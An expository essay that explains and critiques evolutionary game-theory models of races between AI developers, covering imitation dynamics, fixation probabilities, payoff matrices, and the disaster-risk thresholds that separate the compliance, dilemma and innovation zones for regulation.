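# Short and Long Races in Evolutionary Models of Safe AI Development

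## The question and the evolutionary method

Evolutionary models of safe AI development are mathematical games that researchers use to study when competing developers will skip safety work to move faster, and when doing so leaves them all worse off. The models come from evolutionary game theory, which began with the study of contests between animals and has since spread to economics and the social sciences. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts (2020) present the central model in *To Regulate or Not*. In their analysis, the outcome depends on both the expected time to the final prize and the risk of disaster, so two races with the same dangers may need different policies.

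For example, two firms might sell software for reading medical scans. Each can test every release properly, which costs money and delays the release, or skip some tests and ship sooner. The first option is safe development and the second is unsafe development. If only one firm tests properly, the other pulls ahead but risks releasing something that harms patients and losing all it has gained. Both firms earn income from their current products while they work towards a system so much better than the rest that the first to finish it wins a large final prize.

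The distance to that prize can change what the firms do. Suppose the final prize (B) is worth 1,000 and the firms share a market income (b) of 10 in each round of development. If a safe developer needs ten rounds on average to reach the prize (W = 10), the prize is worth 100 per round, ten times the market income. In a short race like this, where B/W is far larger than b, a firm that finishes second loses nearly everything it could have earned, so firms are strongly tempted to put speed first. If W is 1,000, the prize is worth only 1 per round, a tenth of the market income. In such a long race, where B/W is far smaller than b, firms earn most of their income from the market, and a firm loses that income if customers discover that it skipped tests and stop buying. The length of the race doesn't settle what the firms will choose, because that also depends on the disaster risk, the cost of testing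 and how firms come to make such choices.

### Where the model came from

An earlier and simpler model did not include the length of the race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report later published in *AI and Society* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled n teams, each with some level of capability. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and chooses only once. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

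They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ is the top of the range of capabilities. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, where e measures how much it minds a rival's success. Lowering safety also adds ε/n to the risk of disaster, since the team would have won one time in n anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), as long as that is below 1. Two bitter rivals (e = 1) with μ = 1 choose s = 1/2 and end in disaster half the time, and five such rivals do so four times in five.

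Nothing in this set-up corresponds to W. The teams earn nothing before the finish, so they have no income to weigh against the prize. Armstrong and colleagues do mention a dynamic process as a possible refinement, and they describe a ratchet in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others until they reach equilibrium. A longer race gives the teams more time to make these cuts but doesn't change the prize.

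The evolutionary line began with Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, a research agenda from 2019 on how to give competitors reasons to behave safely. The same three, with Santos, circulated the full model as a preprint that year, under a title about the race for "AI supremacy". The journal version of 2020 has "an idealised AI race" in its title, and "AI supremacy" has become "domain supremacy through AI". I take the change to be more than cosmetic

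The prize is now a lead in one field, and how far off that lead is varies by field. In *Evolutionary game theory*, Han (2023) wrote that machines had already surpassed people at chess and soon would at driving, but that an AI able to do everything humans do was probably very distant.

The journal version also hedges on whether a race exists. Belief in one may be enough, since firms that think they are racing will act as if they are. *To Regulate or Not* gives the lack of data on this alleged race as the reason for building a theoretical model.

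### Imitation in place of calculation

A Nash equilibrium is easy to define but less convincing as a description of how people decide. In *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen and Hauert (2008) point to a regress in which A thinks about B, who is thinking about A, and so on. John Maynard Smith and George Price avoided this problem in their 1973 study of animal contests by treating the payoff of a game as reproductive fitness. Successful behaviour then spreads through a population whether or not any animal understands why.

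The same mathematics applies to culture if copying replaces breeding. A developer sees that another is doing well and adopts its approach. Nobody has to know the payoffs or compute an equilibrium. Safe development spreads when safe developers earn more than the others and becomes less common when they earn less.

In the race model, this copying happens on a slower timescale than the race itself. Developers imitate each other based on average payoffs over a whole race, so W measures the number of rounds in a race, not how long a habit takes to spread between firms. It is unclear how well this describes AI companies. Outsiders can see a rival's revenue much more easily than its testing, and they can't easily distinguish a firm that skipped necessary tests and got lucky from one that skipped unnecessary tests.

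For a very large population the standard description is the replicator equation. Let x be the fraction of the population that uses strategy X, while the rest use Y, and write $\pi_{XY}$ for what an X player earns against a Y player. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the average earnings are

$$f_X = x\,\pi_{XX} + (1-x)\,\pi_{XY}, \qquad f_Y = x\,\pi_{YX} + (1-x)\,\pi_{YY},$$

and x changes at the rate

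$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,(f_X - f_Y).$$

X becomes more common whenever its payoff is higher than Y's. The equation includes the factor x(1 − x) because copying can change the strategies' shares only when both are in use. The factor is zero when either strategy is absent, so under this equation a strategy that has died out never returns.

Sometimes one strategy earns more whatever the mix, and it takes over. Sometimes each strategy is the best reply to the other, and the two coexist. The interesting case for a race is the one where each strategy is the best reply to itself. Both uniform populations are then stable, with a tipping point between them at

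$$x^* = \frac{\pi_{YY} - \pi_{XY}}{\pi_{XX} - \pi_{XY} - \pi_{YX} + \pi_{YY}}.$$

### A village of hunters

The usual illustration is the stag hunt. Villagers go out in pairs, and each decides beforehand whether to hunt stag or hare. A stag takes two hunters. Anyone can catch a hare alone. These are the payoffs to the villager whose choice is in the left-hand column:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
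|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 5 | 0 |
| Hunts hare | 3 | 3 |

If everyone in a village hunts stag, switching to hare lowers a villager's payoff from 5 to 3, and if everyone hunts hare, switching to stag lowers it from 3 to 0. Both customs are therefore stable, although everyone is better off when all hunt stag. The tipping point is (3 − 0)/(5 − 0 − 3 + 3) = 0.6, so the village drifts to all stag if more than 60% of villagers hunt stag, and to all hare if fewer do.

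The replicator equation can't show which custom imitation favours over the long run, because where the village ends up depends entirely on where it starts, and it then stays there. Answering that question requires adding chance to the model.

### Small populations and chance

Real populations are finite, and people sometimes copy the wrong person. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, built both facts into a rule that the race model adopts. At each step, chance picks two players, a learner with payoff $f_L$ and a role model with payoff $f_M$. The learner copies the role model with probability

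$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (f_M - f_L)}}.$$

This is the Fermi function, borrowed from statistical physics. The number β, called the intensity of selection, sets how much payoffs matter. At β = 0, the learner copies the other player with probability one half, whatever their payoffs. When β is large, the learner almost always copies a player who earns more than it does and almost never copies one who earns less.

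The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the payoffs. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) points out that multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, while adding a constant to every payoff has no effect. A β that produces weak selection in the village could therefore produce very strong selection in a race for a prize in the thousands.

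The other ingredient is mutation: once in a while a player tries a strategy that nobody else is using. The race model assumes that this is rare enough for the newcomer's strategy either to take over or to die out before the next experiment. The chance that a single newcomer takes over is the fixation probability. In a population of Z players, let $\phi_k$ be the chance that X takes over when k players use it, so that $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_Z = 1$. The number of X players moves by at most one at a time. It follows that each gap $\phi_{k+1} - \phi_k$ equals the gap before it multiplied by $\gamma_k$, the chance of losing an X player divided by the chance of gaining one. Under the Fermi rule $\gamma_k = e^{-\beta(f_X - f_Y)}$, with both payoffs taken at k. The gaps must add up to 1, which fixes the first of them:

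$$\rho_X = \phi_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{Z-1} \prod_{k=1}^{i} \gamma_k}.$$

If payoffs make no difference, every $\gamma_k$ is 1 and the newcomer succeeds with probability 1/Z. Traulsen and colleagues tested a close approximation to this formula on a stag hunt and two other games in a population of 20. It agreed very well with simulations of 10,000 runs per point.

### Which outcome imitation favours

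Now compare the two directions: one X player among Y players, and one Y player among X players. Traulsen and Hauert show that the ratio $\rho_Y / \rho_X$ is simply the product of all the $\gamma_k$. Under the Fermi rule that product is an exponential of summed payoff differences, and X is the likelier invader when

$$(Z-2)\,\pi_{XX} + Z\,\pi_{XY} > Z\,\pi_{YX} + (Z-2)\,\pi_{YY}.$$

In a large population this becomes

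$$\pi_{XX} + \pi_{XY} > \pi_{YX} + \pi_{YY},$$

which is the definition of risk dominance. A risk-dominant strategy earns more against a partner who is equally likely to do either thing. When both uniform outcomes are stable, it is also the one with the larger share of starting points on its side of the tipping point. The intensity β has dropped out of the condition; it affects how strongly imitation favours one side, and not which side.

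For the hunters, the payoffs sum to 5 + 0 = 5 for stag and 3 + 3 = 6 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant, even though a village of hare hunters is poorer. With ten villagers and β = 0.1, a lone hare hunter has a 9.8% chance of taking over a stag-hunting village, and a lone stag hunter has a 4.9% chance of taking over a hare-hunting village. At β = 1, these chances fall to about 1 in 48 and 1 in 53,000.

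These probabilities give the stationary distribution, the share of time the population spends in each uniform state over a very long run. With two strategies tried equally often, X's share is $\rho_X/(\rho_X + \rho_Y)$. The village hunts hare about two-thirds of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.9% of the time at β = 1. The race model has three strategies, so the calculation tracks jumps among three uniform states, and the probability of each jump depends on the matching fixation probability. Han describes a run with 100 development teams.

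When a shared stag is worth more than 3, everyone prefers a village of stag hunters. But in a large village, stag hunting becomes risk-dominant only when the stag is worth more than 6 (6.75 with ten villagers). Between 3 and 6, imitation pulls the village towards the custom that leaves everyone poorer. The race model has a similar gap, with disaster risk in place of the stag's value, and the search for a case for regulation focuses on that gap.

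A stationary distribution is an average over what can be a very long time, though. At β = 1, a lone hare hunter fails to take over a stag-hunting village 47 times out of 48, and the model assumes such experiments are rare. A population that starts with good habits might therefore keep them for longer than matters to policymakers, even if the stationary distribution favours other habits. The model has another difficulty when two strategies coexist, because the average time until one takes over grows exponentially with population size. The assumption that each experiment ends before the next begins then holds only if experiments are extraordinarily rare.

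## The rules and payoffs of the modelled race

Which behaviour spreads by imitation depends on what each strategy earns against each of the others. *To Regulate or Not* derives these payoffs from a race between two developers, such as the two medical-scan firms from the earlier example. How much the firms earn in each round, and how far they move towards the prize, depends on whether each firm worked safely.

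### One round of development

A firm that chooses safe development pays a cost c and moves forward one step. A firm that chooses unsafe development pays nothing and moves forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. In each round, the firms split a market payoff b in proportion to their speed. With probability $p_{fo}$, which represents a simple form of regulation, customers find out that a firm has worked unsafely and refuse its product for that round. The firm then loses that round's income, but detection doesn't slow it down or affect its claim on the prize.

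These rules give the following payoffs for one round. The rows are the firm's own choice and the columns are its rival's choice, with safe first in both cases:

$$\pi = \begin{pmatrix} -c + \dfrac{b}{2} & -c + (1-p_{fo})\dfrac{b}{s+1} + p_{fo}\,b \\[2ex] (1-p_{fo})\dfrac{s\,b}{s+1} & (1-p_{fo}^2)\dfrac{b}{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

In the top left cell, two safe firms move at the same speed, so each takes half the market and pays for its precautions.

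The top right cell gives the payoff to a safe firm whose rival is unsafe. The safe firm still pays c. If customers don't notice that the rival is unsafe, the safe firm gets only the slower firm's share of the market, b/(s + 1). If they do notice, they abandon the rival and the safe firm gets all of b.

The bottom left cell gives the unsafe firm's payoff from the same encounter. The firm gets the larger share, sb/(s + 1), if nobody finds out that it is unsafe, and nothing otherwise.

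In the bottom right cell both firms are unsafe, and each must escape detection to earn anything in a round. A firm that escapes gets half the market if its rival also escapes and the whole market if customers catch the rival. Its average income is therefore $(1-p_{fo})[(1-p_{fo})\,b/2 + p_{fo}\,b]$, which simplifies to the expression in the matrix.

With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection, the payoffs are:

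| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The faster firm takes 60% of the market, a share worth 2.4. The slower firm takes 1.6 and has 0.6 left after paying for its precautions.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, use the same numbers in a game for paid volunteers. They note that unsafe development earns more in every round whatever the rival does, just as betrayal does in the prisoner's dilemma. But in the prisoner's dilemma, two players who betray each other end up worse off than two who cooperate. Here two unsafe firms earn 2 each and two safe firms earn 1 each, and the difference is the cost of the precautions. So without detection, both firms earn more in the round if they both cut corners, and any collective harm has to come from disasters.

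Detection can change which choice earns more. At a detection probability of $p_{fo}$ = 0.5, a firm facing a safe rival still earns more by working unsafely (1.2) than safely (1). Against an unsafe rival, it now earns more by working safely (1.8) than unsafely (1.5). With these values of b, c and s, unsafe work earns more in a single round against either kind of rival when the detection probability is below about 43%, and safe work does when it is above about 58%. Between those values, a firm does best by choosing the opposite of what its rival chooses.

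### How the race ends

In the 2019 preprint a safe developer needs a fixed number of rounds, W, to finish. The later version of the model makes the length uncertain. After each round there is a probability ω that the race needs another one, so the race ends with probability 1 − ω, and the average number of rounds is

$$W = \frac{1}{1-\omega}.$$

A race between safe developers lasts 100 rounds on average if ω is 0.99, and a million if ω is 0.999999. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, say that the model therefore makes no assumption about the time needed to reach the prize. This is slightly overstated, because whoever uses the model still has to choose the average, but the length of any particular race is left open. With an average of 100 rounds (W = 100), half of all races end within 69 rounds and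 about one in ten lasts longer than 230. The time already passed doesn't change the expected time remaining, so after 100 rounds without a winner, firms should still expect 100 more.

An unsafe developer covers the same distance in W/s rounds on average, or 67 instead of 100 when s is 1.5. It always wins the whole prize B against a safe rival. If two developers finish together, they split the prize.

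In the model, the faster firm always wins. This makes sense if both firms are heading for the same finish line at a distance that neither knows, but not if each firm's breakthrough depends on its own luck. If a safe firm had a 1% chance of a breakthrough in each round and an unsafe firm had a 1.5% chance, the safe firm would finish first about 40% of the time. Ruling out such upsets makes speed more valuable than it would be in a race that depended partly on luck.

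### How disasters work

The risk of disaster depends on how often a developer skips precautions:

$$\text{probability of disaster} = p_r \times \frac{\text{unsafe rounds}}{\text{all rounds}}.$$

A developer that is always unsafe faces the full disaster risk $p_r$. One that is unsafe half the time faces half of that risk, and one that is always safe faces none. If a disaster happens, the developer loses everything it has gained in the race, including market income.

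In the baseline model, a disaster affects only the payoff of the firm that causes it. Harm to patients would count only through what that firm loses. A safe firm that came second doesn't inherit the prize when the winner is ruined. This is harsh on safe firms, because in many markets a careful company would expect to pick up at least some of the business when its reckless competitor collapsed. *To Regulate or Not* also analyses a version in which the damage spreads to the other developers.

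The disaster risk also applies to the whole race, not to each round, so races of different lengths with the same $p_r$ can have very different risks per round. Suppose a developer is always unsafe, with $p_r$ = 0.6 and s = 1.5. If W is 100, the developer works for about 67 rounds, and a 60% risk over the whole race corresponds to about 1.4% per round. If W is a million, the same 60% is spread over about 667,000 rounds, or roughly one chance in 730,000 per round. Someone who thinks that every untested release carries a fixed risk should therefore assign a much higher $p_r$ to the longer race.

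### The three strategies and their payoffs

The baseline model has three strategies. An always safe developer (AS) takes precautions in every round, and an always unsafe developer (AU) never does. A conditionally safe developer (CS) starts safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

The model includes CS because a careful firm may not stay careful once it sees a careless rival pulling ahead. Game theorists call the CS strategy tit for tat. In repeated games, it has often promoted cooperation and done better than always defecting.

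The payoffs for a whole race combine the round payoffs with the prize and the disaster risk. Write $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{12}$ for the top row of the round matrix and $\pi_{21}$ and $\pi_{22}$ for the bottom row. The average payoff per round to the strategy in each row, against the strategy in each column, is then:

| | AS | AU | CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS | $\pi_{11} + B/(2W)$ | $\pi_{12}$ | $\pi_{11} + B/(2W)$ |
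| AU | $(1-p_r)\,[\pi_{21} + sB/W]$ | $(1-p_r)\,[\pi_{22} + sB/(2W)]$ | $(1-p_r)\,[\pi_{22} + (s/W)(\pi_{21} - \pi_{22}) + sB/W]$ |
| CS | $\pi_{11} + B/(2W)$ | $\pi_{22} - (s/W)(\pi_{22} - \pi_{12})$ | $\pi_{11} + B/(2W)$ |

These payoffs go into the imitation formulas. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses only AS and AU and explains the four entries for those strategies as follows.

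When two AS developers meet, they finish together after W rounds on average. Each gets half the prize B, or B/(2W) per round. Each also earns the safe firm's market income, $\pi_{11}$, in every round.

When AS meets AU, the unsafe developer finishes first and takes all of B, while the safe developer earns only its market income, $\pi_{12}$. The unsafe developer finishes in W/s rounds, so its prize averages sB/W per round, on top of its market income $\pi_{21}$. It keeps all of this with probability $1-p_r$ and otherwise gets nothing.

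Two AU developers also finish after W/s rounds, but together, so they split the prize. Each gets sB/(2W) per round plus $\pi_{22}$, again with probability $1-p_r$.

Averaging payoffs per round favours speed, because the same prize gives a higher average when divided over fewer rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han use total payoffs instead.

The CS entries follow from the same reasoning. Two CS developers both start safe, so neither ever has an unsafe move to copy, and they earn what two AS developers earn. The same is true when CS meets AS. Against AU, a CS developer is safe in the first round and unsafe in the remaining W/s − 1 rounds. The first round makes up s/W of the race, which is why that fraction appears in two of the entries. From the second round on, CS moves as fast as AU but stays s − 1 steps behind, so AU takes the whole prize.

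This is a serious handicap for tit for tat. In most repeated games, a player who loses out once can limit the damage by retaliating, because most of the rewards still lie ahead. Here one safe round against an unsafe rival is enough to lose B, however long the race goes on afterwards. (The entry for CS against AU also has no factor of $1-p_r$, even though CS works unsafely for nearly the whole race, and this affects the results for long races.)

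### Short and long races in numbers

In *To Regulate or Not*, the early regime consists of short races, where B/W is far above b, and the late regime consists of long races, where B/W is far below b. These definitions do not cover races between the two extremes.

The standard simulations use a prize of 10,000 and a market income of 4. With W = 100, the prize is worth 100 per round, or 25 times b. With W = 1,000,000, it is worth 0.01 per round, which is b divided by 400. Using the same c and s as before and no detection, the average payoffs per round are:

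| Strategy and rival | W = 100 | W = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AS or CS against AS or CS | 51 | 1.005 |
| AS against AU | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| CS against AU | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| AU against AS | 152.4 × (1 − $p_r$) | 2.415 × (1 − $p_r$) |
| AU against CS | 152.0 × (1 − $p_r$) | 2.015 × (1 − $p_r$) |
| AU against AU | 77 × (1 − $p_r$) | 2.008 × (1 − $p_r$) |

In the short race, nearly all of the payoff comes from the prize, B. Two safe developers each earn 51 per round, of which 50 is their share of B. Precautions cost 1 per round, which is trivial next to the 150 per round that the prize is worth to an unsafe winner. Detection hardly matters either, because an unsafe developer caught by customers in every round would lose only 2.4 out of 152.4. For short races, Han and colleagues leave detection out of the round payoffs because the other parameters are enough to explain the results.

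In the long race, the prize adds little to a developer's payoff. Two safe developers each get 0.005 per round from it and 1 from the market. Precautions take half of what each firm earns from its customers. Detection becomes a serious threat, since an unsafe developer would lose 2.4 of its 2.415 per round if customers always caught it.

A safe developer facing an unsafe one earns 0.6 per round in both races. In the short race it would have earned 51 against another safe developer, so its rival's conduct lowers its payoff by 50.4 per round. In the long race, the same conduct lowers it by only about 0.4. Copying the unsafe rival raises its payoff to about 2 in either race, which recovers little of the loss in the short race but more than makes up for it in the long one.

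The words "short" and "long" can be misleading because the number of rounds affects the AS and AU payoffs only through B/W. A million-round race for a prize of 100 million gives these two strategies the same payoffs as a hundred-round race for a prize of 10,000, and both are short races by the definition. A round also has no fixed length in months or years, so a forecast of when some AI system will arrive isn't enough to determine which kind of race its developers are in. That also depends on how large the prize is compared with what the developers can earn along the way.

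### Simplifying assumptions

Among other simplifications, the model gives all developers equal resources. They face the same costs, sell into the same market and gain the same advantage from skipping precautions. In reality, a rich company might test everything and still move at 2 steps per round while a poorer rival skips precautions and moves at 1.5. The safe company would then win, which can't happen in the model.

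Developers also differ in whom they compete with and whom they copy. The baseline model ignores this and assumes that every developer is equally likely to meet every other. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed developers on networks instead. When each developer interacted with four neighbours on a square grid, the results barely changed. But when a few developers had far more connections than the rest, unsafe development became less common under almost all the conditions the researchers tried.

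The model also assumes that developers can gain speed only by cutting corners. Real companies can also speed up by buying more computing power, hiring better engineers or finding a better method, without skipping safety tests. Precautions may even save time if they catch a fault that would have taken months to repair later. The parameter s must therefore include only the speed gained by skipping precautions. If a company is 1.5 times faster than its rival because it has more computers, that difference can't be used to estimate s.

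Another assumption is that safe work never leads to a disaster. Careful developers do have accidents, but adding a background risk common to all developers would only make imitation favour the same strategy less strongly. If every developer had a 20% chance of losing everything whatever it did, every payoff in the matrix would fall by a fifth. Under the Fermi rule, this has the same effect as lowering the intensity of selection β by a fifth.

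If safe developers can also have disasters, $p_r$ should measure only the danger that unsafe work adds. Suppose safe developers have a disaster 20% of the time and unsafe developers 60% of the time. Their chances of avoiding disaster are 0.8 and 0.4, so unsafe work halves a developer's chance of keeping its gains, and $p_r$ should be 0.5. Using 0.6 would overstate the danger that unsafe work adds.

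The time to the prize, W, also doesn't depend on anything that goes wrong in the model. According to the preprint, repeated exposure of unsafe work might lengthen the race, and W may depend on how far people trust AI. For example, a scandal over one firm's scan reader could make hospitals wary of every such product and delay all the firms. Unsafe behaviour in a short race might then push the prize further away and make market income more important. The model can't capture this because W is fixed.

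Finally, developers in the model run one race at a time, and no race affects another. The preprint notes that a very general AI system would need solutions to many smaller problems, some of which may take much longer than others. A company working on several of them could be in a short race and a long race at once. It might use the winnings from one to pay for precautions in the other, or lose customers in both because of a reputation for carelessness in one.

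## Theory and simulation of short races

The payoffs for a short race become much simpler without market income, the cost of precautions and detection, which barely affect them. If the prize per round, B/W, counts as one unit, the payoffs to always safe (AS) and always unsafe (AU) developers are:

| | Rival is AS | Rival is AU |
|---|---|---|
| AS | 1/2 | 0 |
| AU | $(1-p_r)\,s$ | $(1-p_r)\,s/2$ |

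Both unsafe payoffs contain $q = (1-p_r)\,s$, the speed advantage $s$ multiplied by the probability of avoiding a disaster. With $s = 1.5$, $q$ is 0.6 when the disaster risk $p_r$ is 0.6, and 0.15 when it is 0.9.

### Two thresholds and three zones

Developers earn more when all of them are safe than when all are unsafe if 1/2 is greater than q/2, which means that q must be below 1. *To Regulate or Not* writes the condition as

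$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

This is the collective threshold, which is 0.33 at s = 1.5. At that speed, two unsafe developers finish in two-thirds of the time, which raises their prize per round by half. A one-in-three risk of losing everything exactly cancels that gain.

Imitation depends on a different comparison. By the condition for risk dominance, it favours safety when the two safe payoffs add up to more than the two unsafe payoffs. Here that means 1/2 + 0 > q + q/2, so q must be below 1/3:

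$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

This is the selection threshold, which is 0.78 at s = 1.5. It is higher than the collective threshold because it also depends on races between a safe and an unsafe developer, in which the safe one gets nothing and the unsafe one takes the whole prize if it avoids disaster.

The two thresholds create three zones:

| Zone | Developers earn more if all are | Imitation favours | $p_r$ at s = 1.5 | $p_r$ at s = 3 |
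|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | safe | safe | above 0.78 | above 0.89 |
| Dilemma | safe | unsafe | 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Innovation | unsafe | unsafe | below 0.33 | below 0.67 |

A larger speed advantage s raises both thresholds and narrows the dilemma zone between them, which has a width of 2/(3s). At a disaster risk of 0.6, developers with s = 1.5 are in the dilemma zone and developers with s = 3 are in the innovation zone. The risk is the same in both cases, but at s = 3 skipping precautions saves enough time to make up for it.

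Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, concludes that of the three zones, only the dilemma zone requires regulation. *To Regulate or Not* adds that enforcing safety in the innovation zone could do harm, because developers would lose the benefits of speed. Neither threshold includes harm to anyone outside the race.

### What the simulations found

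To check the thresholds, *To Regulate or Not* computes the long-run behavior of a population of 100 developers (Z = 100) when the intensity of selection β is 0.1. The race lasts 100 rounds on average (W = 100), customers detect unsafe work half the time ($p_{fo}$ = 0.5), and the other values, including s = 1.5, are the same as in the earlier examples. At a disaster risk of 0.6, in the dilemma zone, AU developers make up 100% of the population. At 0.9, in the compliance zone, the population consists entirely of AS and conditionally safe (CS) developers.

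With these values, each developer in an all-safe population earns 51 per round. In an all-unsafe population with a disaster risk of 0.6, each earns 30.6 on average, so imitation leaves developers with 40% less than they would earn if all were safe. At a disaster risk of 0.1, each developer in the all-unsafe population earns 68.9 on average, more than in the all-safe one.

Leaving out market income makes little difference here. Including it moves the selection threshold from 0.78 to 0.77 and leaves the collective threshold at 0.33. The zones also stay in place when the population contains only AS and AU, and when β is 0.01 or 0.001, although weaker selection makes the changes between them more gradual.

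*To Regulate or Not* also models disasters that destroy some or all of a safe rival's earnings. This hardly matters in a short race, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one loses the prize anyway and earns only a little from the market.

These computations show that the two simple formulas are good approximations for a finite population and a large but finite prize. Because they use the same payoffs and imitation rule as the algebra, they can't show whether real developers earn such payoffs or copy each other in this way.

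### Why conditional safety does not help

A CS developer loses the prize in its first round against an unsafe rival, and its retaliation doesn't reduce the rival's payoff. In the simulated race, before accounting for disasters, an AU developer earns 151.2 per round against AS and 151.5 against CS. The CS developer earns 1.5 per round against AU, slightly less than the 1.8 that AS earns, because once it switches to unsafe work, customers detect that work half the time. Both amounts are negligible compared with the prize, so AS and CS have the same thresholds in the limit of a dominant prize, and adding CS to the population doesn't change which outcome imitation favours.

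CS would need a way to react before it fell behind. For example, if two scan-reader firms let inspectors examine their release plans, each could match the other's choice in the same round, and neither could gain a lead by skipping tests. The baseline model has no such arrangement.

It also omits the strategy of starting unsafe and then copying the rival, which Fernández Domingos and Han say race models often leave out. Against AS under the baseline rules, with s = 1.5, this strategy would gain half a step in the first round, keep that lead while both developers worked safely, and take the whole prize. Because it would be unsafe in only about one round in a hundred, its disaster risk would be about 0.9% even at $p_r$ = 0.9.

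CS would resist this strategy better than AS. It would answer the first unsafe round with one of its own, and the two developers would then alternate unsafe rounds, each facing about half of the full disaster risk. Conditional safety therefore has some value against an opportunist, although none against a developer that is always unsafe. An opportunist could invade a population of AS developers at risk levels where the three-strategy model predicts lasting safety.

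### Starting points in the compliance zone

The selection threshold shows which behaviour a population would favour over a very long run. How the population changes next also depends on how many of its members behave safely now, which the replicator equation can show. The results below are calculations from the published payoffs, in the limit where the prize outweighs everything else.

Let x be the share of safe developers. A safe developer wins half the prize when it meets another safe one and nothing otherwise, so its average payoff is x/2. An unsafe developer earns q against a safe rival and q/2 against an unsafe one, which averages q(1 + x)/2. Safety spreads when x is greater than q(1 + x), or

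$$x > \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

At s = 1.5 and $p_r$ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.15/0.85, or about 18%. If fewer than 18% of developers are safe, the unsafe ones earn more on average and imitation eliminates safe behaviour, even though these parameter values are well inside the compliance zone.

The all-unsafe population is locally stable at every disaster risk below 1. A lone safe developer loses every race and earns nothing, while the unsafe developers around it earn q/2, which is above zero as long as they have any chance of avoiding disaster. The all-safe population is stable only when q is below 1/2, which means

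$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{2s}.$$

At s = 1.5 this threshold is 0.67, which divides the dilemma zone in two. Between 0.33 and 0.67, unsafe developers earn more whatever the mix of safe and unsafe developers, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.67 and 0.78 the race is a stag hunt, in which safe behaviour lasts only if a large majority of developers start out safe (82% at a disaster risk of 0.7). Above 0.78 the race is still a stag hunt, but safe behaviour can spread even if fewer than half of developers start out safe.

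In the prisoner's dilemma range, developers would go back to unsafe work as soon as outside pressure stopped, whereas in the stag hunt range temporary pressure could be enough if it lifted the share of safe developers past the tipping point. The difference between the two ranges may also explain a small effect in the simulations by Cimpeanu and colleagues. When they placed developers on a grid, some safe development survived near the top of the dilemma zone, where a cluster of safe neighbours could plausibly persist.

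Including market income weakens these results slightly. With the values used in the simulations, the tipping point at $p_r$ = 0.9 falls from 18% to 14%, and the all-unsafe population stops being stable at a disaster risk of about 0.98.

This is compatible with the simulations, in which unsafe development disappears at a disaster risk of 0.9, because they report a long-run average, and a finite population can cross a tipping point by chance if it has enough time. With the same payoffs, a lone AS developer has about one chance in 1,060 of taking over an all-unsafe population, and a lone CS developer has about one in 1,600. A newcomer whose strategy made no difference to its payoff would have one chance in 100. The reverse takeover is so improbable that safe development still accounts for the entire long-run average.

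In a population that began unsafe, about 1,300 isolated attempts at safety would therefore fail, on average, before one succeeded. Stronger selection makes the wait far longer. At β = 1, the value Cimpeanu and colleagues use, the chance that a lone AS developer succeeds falls to about one in $10^{20}$.

*To Regulate or Not* says that regulating unsafe behaviour will have no effect in the compliance zone, but allows that encouraging safety might be useful when developers imitate success only weakly. The calculation suggests that encouragement is needed more when imitation is strong and most developers are already unsafe. The compliance zone doesn't guarantee safety, and rules that got a fifth of developers to work safely could decide the outcome there.

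### How much depends on the loser getting nothing

Unsafe development is this hard to displace because a safe developer that comes second gets none of the prize. In real markets, the runner-up often gets something. But existing models of AI development and regulation largely focus on winner-takes-all races and arms races, according to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field.

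If the loser received a fixed share of the prize above 5% when the race ended, then at a disaster risk of 0.9 a lone safe developer would earn more than the unsafe developers around it, and the all-unsafe population would no longer be stable. If a safe developer could instead continue to the finish and claim the prize when a disaster ruined the winner, the all-unsafe population at s = 1.5 would be unstable above a disaster risk of about 0.43.

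Reducing the prize B for everyone, for example with a tax that took half of any winner's prize, would not move the zones, because B appears in every payoff and cancels out of both thresholds. This holds as long as the remaining prize still outweighs market income.

### Per-round payoffs and total payoffs

The innovation zone depends on averaging payoffs per round, which rewards an early finish. In the simulated race, two safe developers each collect 5,100 over 100 rounds, 5,000 of it from the prize. Two unsafe developers that avoid disaster also collect 5,100 each, but in 67 rounds. The average payoff per round is 51 for each safe developer and 76.5 for each unsafe one. If only the totals matter, the unsafe pair gains nothing from speed, and any risk of disaster makes it worse off.

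The thresholds for total prizes come from setting s to 1 in the simplified payoffs, while still assuming that the unsafe developer wins every mixed race. Developers then do better if all are safe whenever $p_r$ is above 0. Imitation favours safety when 1/2 is greater than $(1-p_r) \times 3/2$, so the selection threshold is 2/3. This holds for any value of s because any lead, however small, wins the whole prize.

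Counting total payoffs therefore removes the innovation zone and extends the dilemma zone so that it runs from 0 to 0.67. At s = 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.2, counting payoffs per round implies that regulators should leave unsafe developers alone, but counting totals implies that the same developers would all gain from a rule that made them work safely. There is a tipping point under either count, and at a disaster risk of 0.9 it is 11% for totals and 18% for payoffs per round.

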